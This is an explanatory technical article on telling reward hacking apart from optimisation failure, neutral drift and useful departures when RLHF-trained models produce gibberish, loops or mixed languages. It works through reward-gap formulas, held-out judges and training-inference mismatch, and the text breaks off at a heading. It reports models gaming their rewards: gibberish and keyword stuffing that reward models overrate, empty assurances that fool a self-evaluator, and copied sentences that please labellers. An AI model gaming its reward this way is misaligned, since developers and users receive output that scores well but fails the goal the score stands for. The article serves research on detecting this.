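# Telling degenerate RLHF text apart from ordinary reward hacking

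## What are the competing explanations of degenerate text?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers usually improve, but partway through a run they sometimes turn into gibberish, a single repeated phrase, or sentences that switch between languages. Text that breaks down in these ways during reinforcement learning is called *degenerate text*, whatever the cause.

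Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg. Gibberish would be something like "Egg bright the seven!! lovely ofwater instantly the". Repetition would be "Put the egg in the water. Put the egg in the water. Put the egg in the water." And language mixing would be "Boil the water first, dann das Ei hineinlegen, and wait seven minutes." (The last answer is a perfectly good recipe for anyone who reads some German, so "degenerate" doesn't always mean "useless".)

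Degenerate text has two common explanations. The first is *reward hacking*, in which a flawed score happens to rate degenerate text highly and training works correctly on a bad target. In the second, the text gets no reward and something in the training updates has broken. Distinguishing the two requires some technical tools, which also reveal two other possible explanations.

### The parts of RLHF

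The *policy* is the model under training. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y, and writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, ρ, and compare the policy with it to measure how far the policy has moved.

The score usually comes from a second network, the *reward model*. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted a function r(x, y) that scored the chosen continuation above the others. Most later work compares answers in pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard model, in which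 the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Only the *difference* between the two scores enters. Add ten to the score of every answer to a given prompt and the model fits the human data exactly as well as before. So a score of 8 means little by itself, whereas a score 3 points above another answer *to the same prompt* means something.

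A *policy-gradient* method next updates the policy. It samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of the tokens in answers that beat some baseline, while lowering the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several small steps on each batch of answers and clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit how much a single batch can change the policy. PPO's baseline normally comes from another network that learns to predict the score.

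Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use that extra network. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as sampling a group of answers to one prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO applies the result to every token in the answer, so a stray German clause in a high-scoring answer gets the same credit as the sound reasoning around it.

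Left alone with a reward model, the policy can wander into text that no labeller ever rated, where the scores are guesswork. So developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference model (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Ziegler and colleagues write the combined reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

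The logarithm is large when the policy gives an answer a much higher probability than the reference model does, and β scales the penalty. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic, while labellers were asked to judge style.

Here r is the *proxy reward*, the score that stands in for what the developers want. The *effective objective* is what the training code actually optimizes, including penalties, bonuses, loss weighting, and any bugs. The two can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. In an invented example, a gibberish answer has r = 3 and a log ratio of 50, while a plain answer has r = 1 and a log ratio of 5. The gibberish has the higher proxy reward, but with β = 0.1 its combined reward is 3 − 5 = −2, against 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the plain answer, so the update pushes the policy away from gibberish. With β = 0.01, the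 combined rewards are 2.5 and 0.95, and the update pushes the policy towards gibberish.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known solution. Models trained this way usually write a *chain of thought*, the working before the final answer. If the check covers only the final answer, the form of the working does not directly affect the score. The best-known case of language mixing occurred in the chain of thought of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

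### What counts as reward hacking?

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if the proxy can favour one policy while the true reward favours the other. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner, under a proxy that pays for the attic alone. A robot that stops cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen and cleans the attic instead goes from 0 to 1 on the proxy and from 2 to 1 on the truth.

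This definition describes what *could* happen with a pair of reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant. Practically every reward model is therefore hackable in this sense, including those behind runs that went fine, so we can't use the definition to determine whether a particular run went wrong by hacking.

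In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a *base policy*, which in RLHF is the reference model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In their RLHF experiment, a larger, more robust reward model stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on it. Training on the smaller proxy model lowered the score to 9.16 without any penalty and raised it to 16.81 with a well-chosen KL penalty.

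The first part of the definition excludes training on the true reward multiplied by −1. The outcome would be terrible, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it isn't reward hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy.

For degenerate text, though, the definition is both too narrow and too loose. It is too narrow because it compares the trained policy only with the base policy, so a model that fills half its answers with filler doesn't count if it still beats the model from before training. It is too loose because it doesn't require the proxy reward to have gone up. Taken literally, it would also cover a run whose optimiser failed, since the resulting policy came out of optimisation on the proxy and is worse than the base. (Laidlaw and colleagues presumably have a working optimiser in mind, since their companion notion of a "hackable" proxy refers to policies that are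 optimal for it.) A diagnosis of degenerate text also needs the condition that the policy gained proxy reward through that text.

People often use the term "reward hacking" without this condition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies it to non-English tokens in a model's stories, and treats a rise in repeated word sequences as another sign of it (a repetition score of 13.58 after one kind of training, against 11.51 for the untrained model). The label may be correct, but it is a claim about which texts the reward favoured, and a repetition score doesn't measure that.

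*RLAR* (2026) reports that three models trained on learned rewards scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because they put their answers in the format required by a different benchmark. The paper calls this "format hacking", which is accurate if the reward models scored the wrong format higher. But the paper's remark about overlooked instructions suggests that the reward models ignored the format. In that case, the wrong format earned no extra reward, so training would not have favoured it.

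Others have criticized "reward hacking" as a blanket term. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists several separate mechanisms under it, from fooling a learned reward to tampering with the test environment, and warns against pooling them into one rate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes exploiting a badly specified training reward from cheating on a task set by the prompt. Degenerate text raises the question of whether the model exploited its training reward. According to the post, nobody can diagnose this without considering the training process, because exploitation is a property of the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward taken together.

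### Four explanations

*Exploitation* is reward hacking in the strict sense, where the policy gains proxy reward through outputs that are worse by the standard the proxy stands for. The clearest example with gibberish is again from Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a model without a KL penalty to maximise the score from a sentiment classifier that stood in for human labellers. The model ended up answering quite different prompts with the same string of words, including "instantly" and "easily". The classifier gave this text a mean score of about +8.0, or 99.97% confidence that it was positive.

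In an *optimisation failure*, degenerate text spreads because the updates are wrong or unstable, even though the reward does not favour it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates one such cause. Large training systems sample text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In one run with this mismatch, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while a matched run without it reached 0.753. These figures measure reward rather than the text itself, but they show that a policy can get much worse at earning the reward it is trained on.

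The strange text may also be a *useful departure*, meaning that it raises both the proxy reward and independently measured success. For example, private shorthand in a chain of thought might help a model solve more problems. DeepMind (2020) illustrated the general point that surprising behavior can be good with Move 37, which its Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. DeepMind placed such solutions on the same spectrum as gaming the score, and saw no objective way to distinguish the two. That seems too pessimistic when there is an independent check. For example, a reader who dislikes a model's prose can still count how many of its proofs are valid.

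*Neutral drift* is a change that neither gains nor loses reward, so the reward signal does not correct it. If only the final number is graded, and the working is equally useful in English or Chinese, the language of the working can drift. Training reinforces Chinese sentences in answers that happen to be right and discourages them in answers that happen to be wrong. These updates cancel on average, but a finite run can still end with a net change in how often the model uses Chinese. Strictly, this requires β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to be at or near zero, because the penalty otherwise penalizes departures from the reference model's habits.

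The *reward gap* also helps to separate the four explanations. It is the mean reward of degenerate answers minus the mean reward of normal answers to the same prompt, both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). The prompt is held fixed because, as the pairwise formula showed, reward models learn differences between answers to one prompt and have no common zero across prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the term differently, for the proxy reward minus the true reward of a single action. The table uses the first definition, with rewards taken from the proxy. A *held-out judge* is a human, a model or an exact check that rates the outputs and plays no part in training.

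| Explanation | Proxy reward as the text spreads | Held-out judgement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises | Falls or stops improving | Positive |
| Optimisation failure | Falls or stalls | Falls | Zero or negative |
| Useful departure | Rises | Rises | Positive |
| Neutral drift | No change due to the text | Usually unchanged; can fall if the judge cares about something the reward ignores | About zero |

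The exploitation row matches the results of experiments with deliberately planted flaws. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planted flaws were biases towards certain words and towards self-praise. After a certain step, the proxy reward kept rising while a clean version of the reward fell or levelled off. The experiments also show that a judge can miss the damage if it measures the wrong thing. The hacked models scored lower on benchmarks close to their training task, but some barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general test.

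The second column is the least reliable of the three because a run's average proxy reward combines the rewards for all its answers. If a model gets better at arithmetic, the average can rise even while a growing minority of its answers become loops that score nothing. The rising average would look like exploitation, but the reward gap, which compares loops with normal answers to the same prompts, would be negative.

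### Coding errors are a separate question

The four explanations concern why a certain kind of text spread, given what the code was pushing up. A bug doesn't belong as a fifth row because it affects what the code was pushing up.

A bug can cause degenerate text in any of these ways. If an error deletes the KL penalty, the policy may find gibberish that the reward model overrates, which is exploitation. An error that multiplies the learning rate by a hundred may simply wreck the policy. If an error disables a penalty for switching languages, the policy may start to mix them because mixing helps it solve problems, or for no reason.

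A bug makes the effective objective differ sharply from the proxy reward, which can lead to a wrong diagnosis from the table. If the code flips the sign of the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues report a bug of theirs did, the policy learns to produce text that the reward model scores low. The proxy reward falls, held-out judges rate the text very poorly, and the reward gap is negative. These results fit the row for optimisation failure, even though the optimiser worked correctly on the target it was given. To tell the two cases apart, the gap can be computed again from the effective objective, the quantity that the code actually maximised. With a flipped sign, this second gap is positive.

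The distinction between these explanations isn't always this clear. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a numerical disagreement between two programs as changing the effective optimisation problem, though there was no coding error. Whether to call that "unstable updates" or "wrong objective" is partly a matter of taste. Either way, it wouldn't be exploitation, because the reward went down.

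### Why the look of the text cannot settle it

The most direct evidence is that a reward model can score one piece of gibberish very low and another very high. Zhang and colleagues scored several kinds of text with a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. Reference answers by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Gibberish that the researchers had optimised against the reward model averaged +33.64 in one set-up and +43.78 in another. Human readers would recognise both kinds of gibberish as nonsense, but they couldn't tell from reading it which kind the reward model overrates, and exploitation depends on that overrating.

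(These were deliberate attacks, with no KL penalty. They show that high-scoring gibberish exists and that reinforcement learning can find it. They don't show how often an ordinary training run does.)

Repetition is even less informative, because language models loop even without being rewarded for it. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) sampled text from existing models, with no reward applied, and found degenerate text in 6.8% of the generations, often a long repeated phrase. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. If a Qwen model starts to loop during RLHF, it may have learned to do so from the reward, or training may merely have disturbed a model that was already prone to looping.

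A model can also be repetitive by giving nearly the same answer every time, even though each answer reads well. Researchers often attribute this to reward hacking, a badly specified reward or too much KL pressure. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these don't fully explain the repetition, because it persists under careful tuning, and that maximising average reward is enough to produce it.

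Fluent text doesn't rule out reward hacking either. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time on one set of news articles, and these sentences were grammatical because journalists had written them. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries for 84% of the articles. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and that the models had learned to satisfy this check.

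## Does the degenerate text earn more reward, and do held-out judges agree?

Anyone with access to a training run can measure the reward gap directly. If the gap is positive, training pushes the model towards the degenerate text. If it is negative, training pushes the model away from that text, so something else must explain why it is spreading.

### How a small gap can take over a model

In an idealised version of policy-gradient training, each step multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

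π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp(η r(x, y)).

The number η sets the step size. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing everything by the total, Z, makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Suppose that a share p of the answers to some prompt is degenerate, that every degenerate answer scores r_D, and that every normal answer scores r_N. One step changes the degenerate share to p · exp(η r_D) / Z and the normal share to (1 − p) · exp(η r_N) / Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z and gives the new odds of degenerate text:

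p_new / (1 − p_new) = p / (1 − p) · exp( η (r_D − r_N) ).

The reward gap is r_D − r_N. Each step multiplies the odds by exp(η × gap), so T steps multiply them by exp(ηT × gap).

If 2% of the answers are degenerate at the start, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. With η = 0.1 and a gap of +0.5, 100 steps multiply the odds by e⁵, about 148. The odds rise to about 3, which is a share of 75%. With a gap of −0.5, 100 steps divide the odds by 148, and the share falls to about 0.01%.

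| Steps | Gap +0.5 | Gap 0 | Gap −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 6.6% | 2% | 0.58% |
| 50 | 20% | 2% | 0.17% |
| 75 | 46% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 75% | 2% | 0.01% |

A half-point difference in reward needn't be conspicuous. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that the scores of the reference model's answers had a standard deviation of 1, so two ordinary answers often differ by more than 0.5.

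The idealised update is also closer to real RLHF than it may look. Starting from the reference model ρ, T steps produce a policy proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(ηT r(x, y)). Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β as proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The two are identical when β = 1/(ηT), which is 0.1 in the example. So a perfectly optimised run with a KL penalty of 0.1 and a reward gap of +0.5 would settle at 75% degenerate text. With the same reward gap and β = 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, practically every answer would be degenerate.

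The right-hand column is the useful one for diagnosis. If degenerate text rises from 2% to 75% while its gap stays at −0.5, the reward can't have caused the increase, at least not in the way the formula describes.

### What the formula leaves out

In practice, answers within a class have different scores. For small steps, the odds of a degenerate answer grow at a rate set by the *current* mean gap, which can change sign during a run. A negative gap at the start therefore doesn't rule out the reward as the cause. Suppose that normal answers score 0, and that nine in ten degenerate answers are loops that score −1. The rest contain a phrase that the reward model overrates, and score +2. The mean gap starts at −0.7. With η = 0.1, the degenerate share shrinks for about five steps as the loops become rarer, then grows as the overrated phrase becomes more common. By step 10 the gap is about +1.1,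 and by step 100 nearly every answer contains the phrase.

In one of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish's average reward similarly rose from −18.15 at the start to +43.78 at the end. Only about 1% of the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt at the start, but all 800 samples did by the end. One negative reading early in a run is therefore weak evidence. It's safer to repeat the measurement at several checkpoints and to score loops, gibberish and mixed languages separately.

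The size of the gap also means less under GRPO than the formula suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If seven normal answers in a group of eight score 1.0 and a degenerate one scores 1.5, the mean is 1.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.165, so the degenerate answer gets an advantage of about 2.6. If it scored 1.005 instead, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the advantage would still be about 2.6. (In practice the normal answers' scores also vary, which reduces the advantage when the gap is tiny.) *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) leaves out the division because dividing weights questions unevenly by difficulty. In runs that do divide, the sign of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

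A bigger complication is that the formula adjusts each answer separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Raising the probability of a phrase on one prompt can raise it on others. Ziegler's model without a KL penalty wrote the same string after unrelated excerpts. Text that gains reward on some prompts can therefore spread to prompts where it loses reward. A negative gap on a handful of prompts doesn't rule this out, so the gap needs to be measured on a fair sample of the training prompts.

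A positive gap shows that degenerate answers score higher, but not that the degenerate *part* earns the points. A model might tend to loop only after it has found the right answer, in which case its looping answers would outscore the rest even though the loops add nothing. Cutting the loop out of an answer and scoring it again would help to show whether the loop itself raises the score.

The comparison also needs normal answers, so it is best run while the model still produces some. If 2% of answers are degenerate and a developer samples eight per prompt, about 15% of prompts will yield at least one degenerate answer. A thousand prompts then give roughly 150 comparisons, which is workable. Once the model writes the same string every time, that checkpoint no longer provides normal answers. The developer can use answers from an earlier checkpoint instead, but those also lack whatever else the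 model has learned since.

Finally, the reward model should score complete answers. Zhang and colleagues truncated one set of their gibberish at various lengths. Every version of up to 1,792 tokens had a lower mean reward than the GPT-5 answers. The mean then jumped from about +7 to above +30 when the reward model scored all 2,048 tokens. Scoring only the opening paragraphs would therefore have shown the gibberish earning less than the GPT-5 answers, when the full text earned more.

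### Gibberish that did earn reward

In Ziegler's sentiment experiment, the simplest case, the model continued excerpts from novels with 24 tokens. Its reward was a classifier's log odds that the text was positive. The gibberish earned about +8.0 on average. The classifier had trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews, so a neutral sentence from a novel would presumably score near zero, several points below the gibberish.

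The classifier overrated an enormous range of gibberish, not just a single string that the model had got stuck on. To see whether variety would help, Ziegler and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its output random. They targeted 30 nats of entropy, roughly the randomness of an even choice among ten trillion continuations. The output became more varied, but it was still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly" is a typical stretch, with the names Liam and Chloe scattered around it), and it still averaged about +8.0.

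The comparison also shows which part of the KL penalty had been keeping the text readable. The penalty splits into two terms:

−β KL(π, ρ) = β · (entropy of π) + β · (mean log-probability of π's text under ρ).

The entropy bonus supplies only the term for entropy. Without the other term, nothing ties the text to ordinary English.

(The classifier was a poor stand-in for people even when the text stayed fluent. Labellers compared a model trained on it, this time with a KL penalty, with a model trained on human preferences, and preferred the latter in 77% of cases.)

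A sentiment classifier from 2019 is easy to exploit, but learned reward models have the same problem. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO against a reward model fitted to preference data. Given a prompt for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, the model began its answer with "enchanting architectural mosaics" and went on to "celestial gardens", with technical terms scattered in between. Fu and colleagues describe the pattern as inserting words that look rewarding into otherwise incoherent text.

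This is probably exploitation, but the evidence is less direct than for the sentiment model, because Fu and colleagues print the answer without its score. They do report that the average proxy reward kept rising while the answers got worse. After one pass through the training data, DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to its starting point in only 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Increasing the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the share of comparisons that the model won, as one would expect if the extra reward came from worse answers. But the same runs also produced long-winded answers and answers that missed the question, and those could account for much of the rise in reward. Scoring the slides answer and a plain outline of a talk would settle whether this kind of degenerate text earns more reward.

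Zhang and colleagues do make that sort of comparison, but with answers from GPT-5 instead of normal answers by the same model. GPT-5's five-sentence story about a girl and her dog scored +30.63, while a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages scored +43.75 on the same prompt. A second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama, showed the same pattern, with an average of +8.12 for GPT-5's answers, −7.94 for random tokens, and +16.86 and +14.81 for two sets of optimised gibberish.

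Random tokens scored badly on both reward models, so to earn high reward with gibberish, the policy has to find the particular nonsense that a reward model overrates. Exploitation is therefore more plausible when a run's gibberish repeats the same odd words, though an unstable optimiser could also leave a model stuck on a few tokens.

### Adding a held-out judge

A positive gap fits both exploitation and a useful departure, and separating the two takes a held-out judge.

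The standard experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human ratings throughout a training run would be very expensive, so the paper used a "gold" reward model in place of the humans. The gold model labelled answers, a second model learned a proxy reward from those labels, and the policy trained on the proxy alone. The researchers tracked both scores during training, and the gold score rose and then fell. Because the experiment is synthetic, the fall shows that the policy moved away from what the gold model measures, which isn't necessarily what people want.

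Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve with a newer type of reward. They gave a language model a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and used the weighted share of criteria that the answer met as the reward. GPT-4o mini graded the training answers. Every 20 steps, the researchers had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers to questions from outside the training set. (They didn't train on the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much.)

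For roughly the first 240 steps of medical training, both scores rose, so the model was improving. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The score of a model trained on science questions fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Meanwhile, the medical model met 98% of the weighted criteria on its training prompts, according to the training judge.

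Can a biased judge produce such a curve? Suppose that the stronger judge's score at step t is

score(t) = quality(t) + c + e(t),

where c is a fixed bias and e(t) is an error that depends on how the model writes at that point. A harsh judge has a negative c, which lowers the whole curve and leaves its shape alone. So a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A changing error could, for instance if the judge disliked a new style more than it deserved.

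Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and look at the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" with hardly any content. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit. The model's scores also fell most on criteria that require substance, such as comparing findings or noticing the patient's context, so dislike of the style alone is an unlikely explanation. The text was repetitive rather than gibberish, so the result is better evidence about repetition than about word salad.

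Rentschler and Roberts provide a cleaner case because they could check the answers exactly. They trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems without giving it the solutions. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator, here the same model, would output "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers. With further training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be right and the final answer repeated over and over. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests.

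They then changed the reward by giving the evaluator the correct number on a small fraction of prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. This is strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the collapse, since a broken optimiser would be unlikely to recover just because one prompt in ten was scored more accurately.

So few prompts may be enough partly because the reward was a logarithm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty but insistent solution raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.8 to 0.99 when the evaluator isn't given the answer, and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.001 when it is. The solution then gains about 0.21 without the answer and loses about 6.7 with it. If the evaluator is given the answer on 10% of prompts, the gains average 0.19 per prompt and the losses 0.67, so the trick lowers the average reward.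 At 1%, the trick would still raise it slightly. The policy can't limit the trick to prompts without an answer, because its input doesn't show which prompts those are.

The two curves should cover the whole run, because a run can go wrong in more than one way. When Fu and colleagues trained a larger Gemma model with PPO, the proxy reward rose between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps while the model won fewer and fewer comparisons. After about 2,600 steps the proxy reward collapsed too, and the model stopped winning any comparisons. The earlier phase looks like exploitation, but the later one looks like an optimisation failure, since the model was now doing badly even by the proxy reward. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would see low reward and bad text and miss the earlier exploitation.

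These curves average over every kind of text, so a sharper test is to have the held-out judge compare the same pairs of degenerate and normal answers used to measure the reward gap. If the proxy reward is higher for the degenerate answer but the judge rates the normal answer to the same prompt higher, that is evidence of exploitation by that kind of text specifically, not just by the run as a whole.

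### When judges are wrong together

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Rentschler and Roberts tried to prevent the collapse by averaging the scores of four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The average reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy had found empty solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

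A little algebra shows why averaging didn't save it. Write judge j's score for an answer as

s_j = quality + b + e_j,

where b is an error that all the judges share and e_j is judge j's own. Averaging many judges shrinks the e_j terms, but the average still contains the whole of b. Training on the average then favours answers with a large b, and every judge in the panel will approve of them. If a fifth judge with the same weakness had stood outside training, it would probably have approved as well.

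Reward models trained on the same preference data are especially likely to share errors. Fu and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, using five models that differed in random seed and learning rate. WARM did much better than a single reward model in the first pass through the data. In the second pass the policy started losing comparisons again, which Fu and colleagues interpret as renewed exploitation. So a good held-out judge should differ from the training reward in more than its random seed. Different training data and a different developer help, although even this can fail, as it did with the four evaluators. An exact check is better still, where one exists.

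Zhang and colleagues searched for gibberish against each of two reward models separately. Their results show that both models have weaknesses, but not that they share the same ones, because the gibberish that worked on one may not work on the other.

People can share errors too. Ziegler and colleagues hired the same pool of labellers to provide the training data and to evaluate the finished models. They call this "perilous", because success shows only that the model has learned to please those labellers. The evaluation used new comparisons, but any habit of the labellers, such as checking for copied sentences, affected both the reward and the evaluation. The right choice wasn't obvious either. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, two of them agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

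The judge also has to measure the right thing. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries from each model for accuracy. They found 29 accurate summaries from the model that copied whole sentences, and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. A judge that scored only accuracy would therefore favor copying, which anyone who wanted a summary in fresh words would call a failure.

For degenerate text, the most likely mistake of this kind is to penalise reasoning for being unreadable. Suppose a model's working switches between English and Chinese and drops half its verbs, but reaches the correct integer more often than before. A judge that rates the whole solution may give it a lower score while the proxy reward rises, which looks exactly like exploitation. But if the proxy stood for correct answers, the text is a useful departure. Judging correctness and readability separately,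 with an exact check for correctness if possible, avoids this mistake. Both results matter because a developer may have good reasons to want readable reasoning, even though this reward didn't stand for readability.

Exact checks can mislead as well. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the prompt during training. Models that earned reward only for a correct final answer learned to rely on it. When the researchers replaced it with a random answer, these models tended to argue for the wrong number. An exact check on the original prompts would have missed this problem because the copied answers were correct. A model that had earned reward for reasoning that actually led from the question to an answer still got over 80% of the altered problems right. A held-out check is more informative on prompts that don't contain the same clues as the training prompts.

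Programs that check answers often read only one part of each answer. Rentschler and Roberts's program read only the last number inside a box. If a model's formatting breaks down before its arithmetic does, a program like this will mark correct answers wrong, and the model will appear to have lost an ability it still has. Reading a sample of the failed answers is enough to catch this.

A judge may also be reliable on ordinary text but much less reliable on the text in question. For example, the reward model's scores in Fu's experiments imply a probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference model's. This probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, where the policy's answer scores roughly 1.4 points higher than the reference answer, but the relationship weakened above that. Training makes these high-scoring answers more common.

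The same caution applies to validating the held-out judge. Two researchers on Fu's team rated 200 pairs of answers by hand. They agreed with their automated judge, GPT-5-nano, about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). But the answers came from training with the team's remedy for reward hacking, which had kept the model stable. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-5-nano rates keyword-stuffed gibberish. To check that, people would need to rate some of the gibberish too.

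## How can text collapse when the reward does not favour it?

When degenerate text spreads despite a negative reward gap, either the updates are going wrong or the training loss favours something other than the reward, and researchers have documented both.

### One model, two probabilities

The *training-inference mismatch* arises between the *sampler*, the program that writes the answers, and the *trainer*, the program that computes the updates. Both hold the same weights, but computers round their numbers, and with rounding the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. (Even a single program may change that order when it handles a different number of answers at once.)

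The mismatch is usually tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* traces it through one sentence by the model Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler and the trainer gave most of the words nearly the same probability. After "The problem states", however, the sampler's most likely token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by line breaks.

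*LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper by Meituan's LongCat team on a model for text, images and sound, reports a more extreme case. During reinforcement learning, the sampler could give a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gave it only about 0.01. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001.

Suppose the two probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.01. The sampler writes this token 40 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, so each appearance should count one fortieth as much. The correction is called the *importance ratio*:

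π_trainer / π_sampler = 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025.

PPO and GRPO already multiply by a ratio, but theirs is the token's probability after an update divided by its probability before the update. If the trainer computes both probabilities, the ratio starts at 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the token gets 40 times its proper weight.

The extra weight matters even when the choice of token makes no difference to the reward. Suppose that every possible next token leads to the same advantage A, meaning that the answer beats the baseline by A whichever token comes next. A correct update would then leave the probabilities alone on average. The update acts on each token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Leaving out the step size, drawing the token raises its logit by A(1 − π), and drawing any other token lowers it by Aπ, where π is the trainer's probability. If the sampler draws the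 token with probability μ, the average change is

A [ μ(1 − π) − (1 − μ)π ] = A(μ − π).

This is zero when the programs agree, and 0.39A when μ = 0.4 and π = 0.01. In a successful answer, the update therefore makes the stray token more likely, although the token contributed nothing. In an unsuccessful answer, it makes the token less likely, so the errors partly cancel over many answers, but they are not guaranteed to cancel in a particular run. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) traces the instability to a drift term in the policy gradient, and removes it by subtracting the sampler's average at each point in the text. In this simple case, that average is μ − π.

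Dividing by the sampler's probability gives the stray token its proper weight, but causes trouble when the sampler's probability is much lower than the trainer's. If the sampler's probability is 0.01 and the trainer's is 0.4, the ratio is 40. PPO's clipping, which typically limits ratios to about 1.2, doesn't help when the answer scored badly. PPO uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped values, and with an advantage of −1 that means −40 rather than −1.2. A single token then has as much weight in the update as 40 ordinary ones. The sampler draws such tokens only one time in a hundred, so the average over many batches is correct, but a few of them can dominate a single batch.

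### From stray tokens to garbled text

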